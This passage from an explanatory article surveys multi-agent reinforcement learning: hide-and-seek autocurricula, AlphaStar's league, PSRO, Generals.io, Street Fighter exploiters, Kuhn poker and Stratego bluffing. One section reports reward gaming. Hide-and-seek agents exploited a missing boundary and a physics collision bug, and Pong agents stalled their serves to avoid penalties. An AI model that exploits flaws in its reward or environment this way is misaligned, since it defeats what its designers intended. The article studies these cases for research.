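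The first four strategies did not surprise the researchers, who thought that locking the ramps away would be the last. The seekers found no answer to it for about 280 million more games. During that time the hiders seemed to be doing well on test 2, which is whether they play a best response to the opponents they actually meet. Test 3 is whether any opponent could beat them, and the seekers eventually did, by box surfing. The same caution applies to the final defence, which *Ready or Not*, a short article on the experiment, describes as unbeatable. The evidence shows only that these seekers did not beat it, though Baker and colleagues did think a seventh strategy was unlikely because the arena offered a limited number of useful things to do.

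### How a fixed reward keeps setting new tasks

A few months earlier, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had proposed a general explanation in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine someone playing Go alone, trying to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. A second player placing white stones changes the problem with every move. As each player improves, the other needs new skills.

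A curriculum in machine learning is a sequence of tasks that a designer arranges to help a learner progress. Leibo and colleagues call the sequence an "autocurriculum" when the learners generate it themselves by adapting to one another. Each new task is a "challenge", which they define as a change in how valuable one policy is compared with others.

In hide-and-seek, a ramp is of little use to a seeker at first, because chasing the hiders works well enough. Once the hiders build shelters, chasing leaves the seeker stuck outside, losing a point at every step. If it happens to push a ramp against the wall and climb over, it earns far more than usual, and training reinforces the move. As more seekers use ramps, hiders that leave the ramps lying around start to lose. Hiders that happen to lock one away now do better, and training reinforces that instead. The behaviour that earns the most reward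 therefore keeps changing under the same reward formula.

Leibo and colleagues call it "exploration by exploitation" when agents try new things because their old behaviour has stopped working, without any separate incentive to explore. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) still uses this argument for multi-agent training, on the grounds that a single agent stops learning once it has mastered its task and designing more tasks by hand takes a lot of work.

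Competition does not always produce new challenges. The cycle in rock-paper-scissors is an autocurriculum too, and Leibo and colleagues warn that agents in larger games can also repeat the same strategies if they forget how to beat older ones. Hide-and-seek mostly avoided this because the skills built on one another. For example, hiders who lock the ramps away still need a shelter, and seekers who ride boxes still need a ramp.

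Training against varied opponents is one safeguard against forgetting, and it became central to work on StarCraft II. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea from evolutionary computing to Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a pursuit game. Their method fixes a set of strategies for one side, evolves many different responses for the other, and then swaps sides. Choosing the next opponents by their tournament results produced better and more varied strategies than choosing them by how differently they behaved. They point out that self-play searches for the most robust strategy rather than every way of beating an opponent. A run like OpenAI's may therefore miss other strategies that would have worked.

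### What the designers wanted and what the reward paid for

An early version of the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes how the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. This strategy always won, and the reward formula gave hiders exactly as much for running through empty space as for sitting in a well-built shelter. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

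In the enclosed arena, some hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This served the same purpose as locking the ramp, but it relied on an error in how the simulator handled collisions. The designers wanted strategies that a person might try in a real game, and they had assumed that solid objects would stay solid.

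Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, which are given for something other than what the designer wants, from flawed environments, in which the reward is right but the simulated world allows an unintended way of earning it. Endless running could count as either, and the researchers changed both the reward and the arena to stop it.

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) describes a simpler case, a cooperative version of Pong in which both players lost a point whenever either one missed the ball. The players learned to keep long rallies going, as intended, but they also learned to delay serving. They earned no reward for playing and could only lose points while the ball was in play, so delaying the serve avoided the penalty.

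All of this behaviour is rational by any test based on the reward that actions earn. If a hider could have raised its score by using the gap in the wall but ignored it, it would have done worse by tests 1 and 2. The designers' wishes affect learning only through the reward and the rules of the simulated world, so an agent cannot tell a clever trick from a bug.

People can also disagree about whether box surfing is an invention or a fault, and the answer depends on what the designers wanted the arena to represent. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing was unexpected and exciting, and the 2019 paper includes it in the six strategies. But the paper also lists it among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment, and describes preventing such behaviour as a problem for future research.

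### How much depended on the arena

Baker and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the environment's design. When they reduced random variation in features such as team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls, fewer of the six strategies appeared. In some versions, the hiders just ran away and used boxes as movable shields. *AutoDIME* (2022) used a simpler arena with a single room in one corner, where the full sequence has only four stages and ends with defence against ramps.

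The agents' abilities also affect what they learn. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a separate study in which a hider learned from what it could see, found that hiders at a disadvantage learned more about their surroundings, including whether the seeker could see them. A hider that was too strong could escape without learning this.

The most faithful replication is in *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning. The system used the same arena, network and training settings as OpenAI and reproduced the first four strategies up to five times faster. The other training systems the researchers tried could not handle the task. When the researchers doubled the arena's area but kept the computing power the same, the agents took almost twice as long to reach the fourth strategy. The replication is good evidence that the early sequence was not a fluke, but it did not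 cover box surfing, and Yi Wu worked on both projects.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, offer much weaker evidence of unplanned strategies. Because their agents could fly, the researchers replaced the ramps with windows and doors that hiders could block. The hiders learned to block them when the difficulty increased in stages, but without the stages they only ran away. The researchers also rewarded hiders directly for closing a door or window, whereas OpenAI's hiders had to discover that a closed room was useful. Kamal and colleagues compare their 2.3 million steps with OpenAI's 25 million, but OpenAI's figure is the number of games, each 240 steps long, for a total of about 6 billion steps.

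### Curiosity and transfer

Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity-driven training to find out whether competition was responsible for the tool use. The curiosity-driven method counts how often agents have been in each situation and rewards them more for reaching rare ones. When the counts covered only the positions of the boxes, the agents learned to move boxes to new places. With counts over the full state that the hide-and-seek agents used, they moved objects around without apparent direction and did not build shelters.

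The comparison supports the view that opponents gave the agents a reason to use objects in particular ways. It is less convincing as a general ranking of the two methods, because the researchers judged behaviour partly by how well people could make sense of it, and a curious agent is rewarded for scattering boxes in new arrangements.

The researchers then tested whether the skills learned in hide-and-seek carried over to five new tasks. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with curiosity-trained agents and with networks trained from scratch.

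| New task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock several boxes in the right order | Slightly better than both |
| Move boxes to marked positions | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many objects moved left or right | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as networks starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

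The agents had played hundreds of millions of games in which shelters were essential, yet they had no head start in building one for a different purpose. OpenAI's explanation is that the network could not easily reuse the skill because it was too entangled with the rest of what the network had learned. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about self-play in general, that without some pressure to reuse a compact set of skills, it may only accumulate brittle policies and tricks that work in one task.

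### Trial and error or insight

Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the agents needed an enormous amount of experience. At one game a minute, a person would take about 870 years to play 458 million games without a break. *Ready or Not* argues that methods like this only work in simulation, because a physical robot might wear out after a few thousand games.

A deeper objection is that so much practice can produce a useful habit without any understanding of why it works. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work was meant to imitate evolution, which fits an animal to one niche, or the ability of people and other animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The World Economic Forum's *This is how humans have learned to used tools to solve problems* (2020) describes MIT research which found that people approach physical problems of this kind by drawing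 on similar situations they know, imagining the effects of an action before trying it, and quickly changing their approach when it fails. The hide-and-seek agents started with no such knowledge, and their strategies changed over millions of games.

The agents adapted their shelters to new layouts rather than memorising a fixed series of movements, since the walls and objects were in different places from game to game. The curiosity experiment also suggests that a large amount of practice is not enough by itself. But the transfer results favour Toussaint's first description. The agents could handle new versions of the game they had trained on, but showed little ability to use the same skills elsewhere. Baker himself said they were very far from anything he would consider intelligent.

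*AgentGarten* (2026) instead used a pretrained AI model, which already had general knowledge of objects and tools, in a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. The agents saw the arena through generated images and acted by writing short computer programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed their mistakes and wrote down lessons for the next round. The hiders were building shelters by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers were using ramps by round 10, after at most 50. In 2019, the same strategies took 25 million and 100 million games.

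These numbers do not measure how much faster the new agents learn, as *AgentGarten* acknowledges. The 2019 agents had to learn from scratch that objects could be useful, while a pretrained model may have been trained on descriptions of OpenAI's experiment. But the new agents came closer to the quick revision that the MIT researchers described. When one seeker's jump from a ramp fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

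## StarCraft II: training against a population of opponents

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy left the earlier ones useful, so the agents mostly kept what they had learned. Agents are more likely to forget strategies in StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and scout a largely hidden map in real time. A rush (an early attack) tends to beat a player who has spent everything on expanding the economy. A player who prepares for the rush tends to beat it, but falls behind an opponent who expanded instead. If a network trains only against its latest copy and that copy stops rushing, defending against rushes no longer earns any reward, and later updates can overwrite the skill.

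Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured this forgetting while developing AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). In a simplified setting with one map and one match-up, they compared four ways of choosing training opponents. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They also recorded each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often.

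| Training opponents | Elo | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained against the latest copy of itself came within 21 Elo points of the agent trained with the best method, but it lost more often than it won against the past version it found hardest to beat. Playing all past versions equally prevented this but wasted many games on opponents the agent already beat almost every time.

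### The spinning top

Strength is transitive when A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is entirely non-transitive, while most games that people play seriously are partly transitive. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies stacked by overall strength. The width of the stack at each height shows how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. Very few strategies lose to everything, so the bottom is a point. The middle is wide because players of moderate skill have many styles that counter one another. The stack narrows again near the top, where results depend more on skill than on style.

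A theorem proves part of this picture. In a long game, a strategy can use its opening moves as an identifying code, then win or lose on purpose depending on its opponent's code. If each player can send *n* bits before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of at least 2^*n* strategies (rounded down). For tic-tac-toe, *n* is 5.58, which gives a cycle of at least 47 strategies. For Go, *n* is at least 1,000. These are weak strategies that no person would bother to play. The evidence that the top is narrow comes from Czarnecki and colleagues' analysis of nine games, which found the spinning-top shape, and not from the theorem.

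The width affects how large a population a learner needs. Suppose a game's strategies divide into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. A learner keeps a population of fixed size and admits a new strategy only if it beats every current member. A population of one can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If the population already holds all three, a new strategy that beats them all must come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this procedure converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. A learner that starts above the wide middle should therefore need a smaller population than one that starts from random play.

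### Growing a population

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, adds strategies only as needed. An "oracle" is any procedure that returns a best response. In each round, the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far. It then searches the full game for each player's best response to that equilibrium and adds those responses to the set. The algorithm stops when no best response improves on the equilibrium.

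Suppose that in a toy version of StarCraft, a rush beats expanding in 80% of games, expanding beats defending in 70%, and defending beats a rush in 60%. If both players start with expanding, the algorithm takes three rounds.

| Round | Strategies found | Equilibrium among them | Best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expand | Always expand | Rush, which wins 80% |
| 2 | Expand, rush | Always rush | Defend, which wins 60% |
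| 3 | Expand, rush, defend | Expand 1/6, rush 1/3, defend 1/2 | Nothing wins more than 50% |

A learner that responded only to the latest strategy would cycle through the three strategies, returning from defending to expanding each time. Double oracle keeps all three and finds the proportions at which none of them has an advantage. In this example it had to discover every strategy in the game, which is the worst case. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives rock-paper-scissors as another example, but cites evidence that equilibria in many longer games use a smaller share of the strategies.

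StarCraft has no payoff table and far too many strategies to search one by one. For games like this, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which follow the same loop but use neural networks and estimates:

1. Start with one policy for each player that chooses actions at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often to draw each policy as an opponent.
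4. Train a new network by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn in those proportions.
5. Add the network to the population, play the missing match-ups and return to step 3.

Drawing every past policy equally in step 3 gives a version of fictitious play, and drawing from the equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues were concerned that a network trained only against the equilibrium would never play against the policies the equilibrium leaves out, so they gave every policy at least a small chance of being drawn.

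They also measured how closely independent learners fit the partners they trained with, which they called joint-policy correlation. In their laser tag game, two agents with a limited view move around a small map and score by hitting each other with a beam. They trained several pairs in runs that differed only in random seed, then matched agents from different runs. On one map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them, while mixed pairs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where the agents saw less of the arena, the loss was 71.7%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%.

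The scores show that each agent's behaviour depended heavily on one particular partner. In two other games that required little coordination, the loss was close to zero. Because the scores add up both players' points, they do not show which agent would win.

Training against a mixture reduces precision. In a small version of poker with a six-card deck, PSRO and its parallel version won more than neural fictitious play against a set of fixed opponents. They were therefore better at exploiting weak opponents, as in test 2 (playing a best response to the opponents actually met), but neural fictitious play eventually came closer than they did to being unexploitable, as test 3 requires.

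### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

Imitation solved an exploration problem. At each step AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions, and a game lasts thousands of steps. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions needed to make aircraft effective. The designers therefore penalised the agent during reinforcement learning for moving far from the imitation policy, and sometimes rewarded it for following a build order sampled from a human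 game. In the simplified setting, agents trained without human data reached an Elo of 149. Starting from the imitation network raised this to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the sampled build orders raised it to 1,540.

The reward for the game itself was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Opponents came from a "league" of learning agents and their frozen earlier versions. Each of StarCraft's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so 12 agents were learning at any time.

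The main agents were the ones the designers wanted to keep. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat.

Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset it to the imitation network, so it had to find a weakness again. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat, and had a 25% chance of being reset each time the system added a copy of them. Neither type had to be a good all-round player, because its purpose was to give the main agents weaknesses to fix.

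Prioritised fictitious self-play determined which past members an agent met. Agent A drew opponent B with probability

*f*(A's win rate against B) / Σ over C of *f*(A's win rate against C)

where C runs over all the candidates. The usual choice was *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, which favours opponents that A struggles to beat. If A beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games and *p* is 2, it draws them 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. An opponent that A always beats never appears. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents near their own level. In the same example, this would give 18%, 50% and 32%.

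Adding exploiters improved performance substantially. In the simplified setting, a league of main agents alone reached an Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. A separate measure of the whole league's performance against the other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

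The full training run lasted 44 days and created almost 900 league members. Vinyals and colleagues then had the final agents play on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts and with limits on how fast they could act. The agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Their ratings placed them above 99.8% of ranked human players and in Grandmaster, the highest tier, with all three races.

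### Rational relative to a population

A main agent is trained to best-respond to a mixture of opponents, so an agent that does well in the league does well on test 2 for that mixture. The matchmaking rule favours the hardest opponents, which also pushes the agent towards success on test 3, but only to the extent that the league contains strategies that exploit its mistakes. In the second round of the toy example, the population contains only expanding and rushing. Always rushing is unbeatable within that population, but defending, which is not yet in it, would beat rushing 60% of the time.

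The variety of the population therefore matters more than its size. Nine hundred opponents that all rush would not test how an agent copes with a good defence. AlphaStar's league drew its variety from human strategies and from the exploiters. This seemed to work, since the main exploiters did worse over time and the main agents improved against a separate set of opponents trained to follow particular human strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the exploiters by giving them specific goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses.

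AlphaStar's Battle.net rating is also relative to a population, in this case people who did not know they were playing against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions did not directly test whether an opponent could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly.

### A Generals.io agent without a league

In 2026 a much simpler method reached the top of another strategy game, Generals.io. Two players move armies at the same time on a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, most of it hidden, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network with PPO against its current self, using only the final win or loss as a reward. They used no human games and no population of opponents, and training took seven days on four graphics processors.

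The agent played on the public one-on-one ladder for two months, winning 946 of 1,147 rated games and coming first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, another top player, 32 to 18.

An earlier agent from the same project relied on all the aids that this one dropped. In a developer's account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka (2026) describes how the earlier agent imitated human games, received extra rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, and trained against a pool of three past agents. It reached the top 25. Without the extra rewards, it had settled into constant attacking, and players who knew how to defend could beat it. Straka attributes these limits to the agent's lack of experience. The old simulator ran about 3,500 steps a second, while the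 new one exceeds 40 million on a single processor.

More training seems to reduce the need for extra rewards. In a controlled comparison, Straka and colleagues found that extra rewards gave agents a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training but only 90 after 48. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much data as the agents in that comparison.

The training method still included some aids, however. Early games started with the generals only two to six steps apart, so that even random play would sometimes capture one, and the distance grew as the agent improved. The version that competed on the ladder used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. From the 4,000th iteration on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues suggest that it may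 retain skills against opponents that the latest network no longer trains against. If so, averaging gives a single network some of the benefit of training against a population.

### Exploiters in Street Fighter

Results from fighting games are less encouraging. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Street Fighter II from the screen image, with both sides playing the same character. They froze the best agent from each method and trained a new PPO agent to beat it. The table gives separate figures for agents playing on the left and right of the screen.

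| Method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent PPO, one side learning more slowly | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| AlphaStar-style league | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| The game's own scripted opponent | 1,395 / 1,541 | Not tested |

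An equilibrium player would hold any exploiter to about 50%. Every trained agent fell far short of this, and people could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. PSRO and the league were clearly stronger by Elo but hardly less exploitable than the independent learners. On the right-hand side, the exploiter did better against the league agent than against independent PPO. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reprints these figures unchanged, so they are not evidence about newer methods.

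### Why the results differ

The Generals.io and Street Fighter results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A ladder rating measures how well a player does against the people who use the ladder. An exploiter can practise against one frozen policy for as long as it keeps improving, and it needs to find only one weakness. Straka and colleagues report no test against a trained exploiter. The closest evidence is the series against Mithraaaa, who won only 26% of 256 games. Mithraaaa played more games against the agent than any one person played against AlphaStar, but had far less practice than a trained exploiter gets. Trained adversaries have beaten superhuman Go programs, so a high rating does not rule out a serious weakness.

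The Generals.io agent also had far more training. Straka reports a total of 260 billion steps, compared with between about 50 million and 700 million for the Street Fighter methods. Li and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method. In the benchmark on small games of imperfect information, PPO did well only after careful tuning and with an unusually large bonus for randomness, so the Street Fighter agents may have been more predictable than necessary.

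The difference between Generals.io and AlphaStar may depend more on exploration. A Generals.io player has at most 4,761 options per turn, and a random player occasionally wins when the generals start close together. StarCraft has no such easy start, which would explain why agents trained without human data did so badly there. But the lack of an easy start does not show whether the league was necessary. AlphaStar's designers found that exploiters helped at a fixed and fairly small training budget, and nobody has shown whether that benefit would shrink with more experience, as the benefit of extra rewards did in Generals.io.

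The training code for the Generals.io agent is public, so researchers could freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it, as Li and colleagues did in Street Fighter. If the exploiter won little more than half its games, that would be good evidence that enough self-play can replace a population. If it won 90%, the agent would be no closer to passing test 3 than the Street Fighter agents, even though it has beaten the strongest human players.

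## Stratego: how bluffing is learned

In StarCraft II and Generals.io, a player can uncover much of the hidden map by scouting. Poker players have to infer the opponent's cards from the bets, so each has a reason to bet misleadingly. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) showed that bluffing follows from the size of the stakes, despite its reputation as a psychological skill that mathematics cannot capture.

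### Why a perfect player bluffs

Kuhn's game has two players and three cards, such as a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes 1 and draws a card. The first player bets 1 or passes. A player who passes after a bet folds and loses the ante. Two bets or two passes in a row lead to a showdown, which the higher card wins. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first player can still call or fold.

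Betting with the jack is a bluff, because the jack loses every showdown. A player facing a bet should always call with the king and fold with the jack, so the only hard decision is what to do with the queen. After the bet, the pot holds 3 (two antes and the bet), and calling costs 1. If a fraction *p* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 more than folding, so the two do equally well when *p* is a quarter. The bettor is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, so a quarter of the bets are bluffs if the bettor bets the jack one third as often as the king.

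The opponent can exploit any other ratio. The table shows the results of three bluffing rates against an opponent who replies as well as possible. In each case, the first player always bets with the king. With the queen, the first player always passes, then calls two thirds of the time if the opponent bets.

| First player bets the jack | Opponent's best reply with the queen | First player's average per hand |
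|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | −1/9 |
| One third of the time | Calling and folding are equally good | −1/18 |
| Always | Call | −5/18 |

The first player loses on average even with perfect play, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first. A first player who never bluffs loses twice as much, because an opponent with the queen then folds whenever the first player bets the king.

The middle row is one of a family of equilibrium policies. The first player can choose any α from 0 to 1/3 and bet the jack with probability α and the king with probability 3α. After passing with the queen, the first player calls a bet with probability α + 1/3. The value of the game is −1/18 for every α. At α = 0, the first player always passes at first, even with the king. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which is about learning to exploit weak poker players, uses the policy at α = 1/3 as its equilibrium opponent. The second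 player has only one equilibrium policy, which is to bet the jack a third of the time after a pass, call with the queen a third of the time, and always bet or call with the king.

Against that policy, a bluff earns the first player no more than a pass. Passing with the jack always loses 1. Betting it also loses 1 on average, because it loses 2 against the king and breaks even against the queen. Bluffing helps by making opponents call when the first player has the king. A first player who always bets the king and never the jack would therefore pass test 2 (playing a best response) against this opponent but fail test 3 (being unexploitable).

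Kuhn also varied the stakes. With an ante of *a* and a bet of *b*, a caller risks *b* to win 2*a* + *b*, so the right ratio of bluffs to bets with the king is *b*/(2*a* + *b*). If the bet is smaller than the ante, both players bluff in this ratio. If it is between one and two times the ante, only the second player bluffs, and at exactly twice the ante neither does.

### How a learner comes to bluff

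Policy-gradient training can produce bluffing without any notion of deception. Suppose the second player begins by folding the queen to every bet. Betting the jack then loses 2 half the time and wins 1 half the time, for an average of −0.5, compared with −1 for passing, so training makes this bluff more likely. As bluffs become more common, calling with the queen starts to do better than folding, and training makes the second player call more. Once the second player calls with the queen more than a third of the time, bluffing does worse than passing and becomes rarer.

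These adjustments can cycle around the equilibrium, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, and regularisation can damp the cycling in the same way. Kuhn defines a bluff as betting with the lowest card, so what such a learner ends up doing counts as bluffing, though some philosophers would also require an intention to deceive.

### Forty hidden pieces

Stratego is a two-player board game played on a 10 × 10 grid. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag, several Bombs and an army ranked from the Spy up to the Marshal. The players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an opposing piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the Flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move.

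A piece's behaviour gives clues to its identity. Bombs and Flags cannot move, and a piece that chases a Colonel is probably something stronger. Players can exploit these inferences by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong or by leaving a strong one inactive.

Chess programs can analyse a position without considering how the players reached it. In poker, the value of calling a bet depends on how often the opponent would have made the same bet with other cards, so the leading poker programs keep track of every hand the players might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible starting hands, but Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain that the poker methods need more computing resources as the amount of hidden information grows, which makes them unusable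 for Stratego.

The game's size also makes it impossible to calculate exploitability exactly. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Stratego player DeepNash, gives the size of the game tree as about 10^535 nodes.

### DeepNash

DeepNash learned entirely by self-play and chose its moves without search. Its training method, regularised Nash dynamics, adjusts the reward instead of adding a penalty to the policy update:

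adjusted reward = *r* − η log(π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) + η log(π′(*a*′)/π′_ref(*a*′))

Here *r* is the game's own reward, π and π′ are the two players' policies, *a* and *a*′ are their actions, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player loses reward for choosing an action that is more likely under their current policy than under the reference policy, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

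Because a fixed reference biases the result, DeepNash's designers made each resulting policy the new reference and repeated the process. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock is worth 2, a uniform reference and a temperature of 0.5 produced a policy that an opponent could beat by 0.12 a round. Using that policy as the next reference reduced this to 0.07, and repeating the step reduced it to 0.05.

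DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, using 1,024 of Google's TPU nodes. It then won at least 97% of its games against each existing Stratego program it played. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon, which put it among the site's top three players.

DeepNash also learned to bluff. In one game, it chased an opponent's Colonel with an unidentified Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal and attacked it with the Spy, which can capture a Marshal but loses to a Scout. DeepNash's designers cautioned against reading words such as "bluff" as claims about the program's mental states.

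In DeepMind's announcement, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) described DeepNash's style of play as converging to a Nash equilibrium. The method was designed to do this, but later results suggest that DeepNash was still some way from equilibrium. In demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, it won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it. An equilibrium player can lose individual games, but it would at least break even on average against any opponent.

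Sokota and colleagues also think the Gravon result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most serious players had left the site by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but their criticism is consistent with the championship results.

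### How Ataraxos learned to play

Their program, Ataraxos, was the first to play Stratego at a superhuman level. It has three neural networks:

- The setup network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time, taking into account the pieces it has already placed.
- The move network gives a probability for each legal move and predicts whether the player will win, lose or draw.
- The belief network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are.

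The setup and move networks trained together by self-play, without human games. The setup network arranged the pieces for each game, and the result helped train both networks. Afterwards, the belief network trained on games between copies of the finished player. The computer has access to the identity of every piece in these games, so it can compare the network's predictions with the truth. The network predicts the pieces' identities one at a time, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones. For example, if it has already placed the Marshal on one square, it can rule out the Marshal everywhere else.

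The most important part of the training was a schedule that linked the strength of regularisation to the size of the updates. The move network's reference policy randomly picks first a movable piece and then one of its legal moves. The penalty for deviating from this reference was 0.05/*t*^0.3, where *t* is the training iteration. It fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 by the end of training, after roughly 42,000 iterations. The learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, stayed at its maximum for about the first 2,300 iterations and then fell to a twentieth of that by about iteration 35,000.

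Early in training, therefore, the policy changed quickly, but the penalty kept it highly random. Later it could move further from random play, but only in small steps. Sokota and colleagues compare the randomness to a reserve of energy. If they reduced the penalty too slowly, the player remained weak. If they reduced it too fast, the policy improved rapidly at first, but then lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit, like a poker player who bets only with the king.

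Ataraxos also trained its move network only on moves with a large estimated advantage, positive or negative, which excluded at least three quarters of the moves it played. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster. It also improved the final player, for reasons that Sokota and colleagues do not yet understand. Straka and colleagues used the same technique in Generals.io, where it halved the computation per iteration.

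The self-play training took one week on 16 H100 graphics processors and covered 163 million games. Training the belief network took another four days on four processors. At 2025 prices, the total cost was under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos also used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, so cheaper computing explains only part of the difference in cost.

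### Looking ahead without seeing the pieces

During a match, Ataraxos uses search to improve on the move network's choices:

1. The belief network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. With 20 legal moves available, it would generate about 50 complete sets.
2. For each legal move and each set of identities, the program plays the game forward for 40 moves, counting both players' turns. The move network plays both sides.
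3. The program averages the move network's predictions of the result at the end of these continuations, which gives an estimated value *q* for each legal move.
4. It updates the probabilities for the current decision and draws its move from them.

The update has the same form as magnetic mirror descent:

π_search ∝ [ e^*q* · ρ^α · π^β ]^(1/(α+β))

Here π is the move network's policy, ρ is the random reference policy, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. On a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, raising a move's estimated value by 0.05 makes it about ten times as likely relative to the others. This strongly favours better moves, but the choice remains random, so the opponent cannot deduce from a move which pieces the player has.

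The search avoids the heaviest computation in the poker methods, which is solving the rest of the game for every possible arrangement. Instead, it simulates play continuing roughly as it did in training and looks for one improvement to the current decision. Bluffs keep their value because the simulated opponent's moves depend only on what the opponent could see.

Sokota and colleagues tested the search by removing one part at a time.

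| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search without the belief network's trained guesses | 2,148 |
| Search without the pull towards random play | 2,174 |
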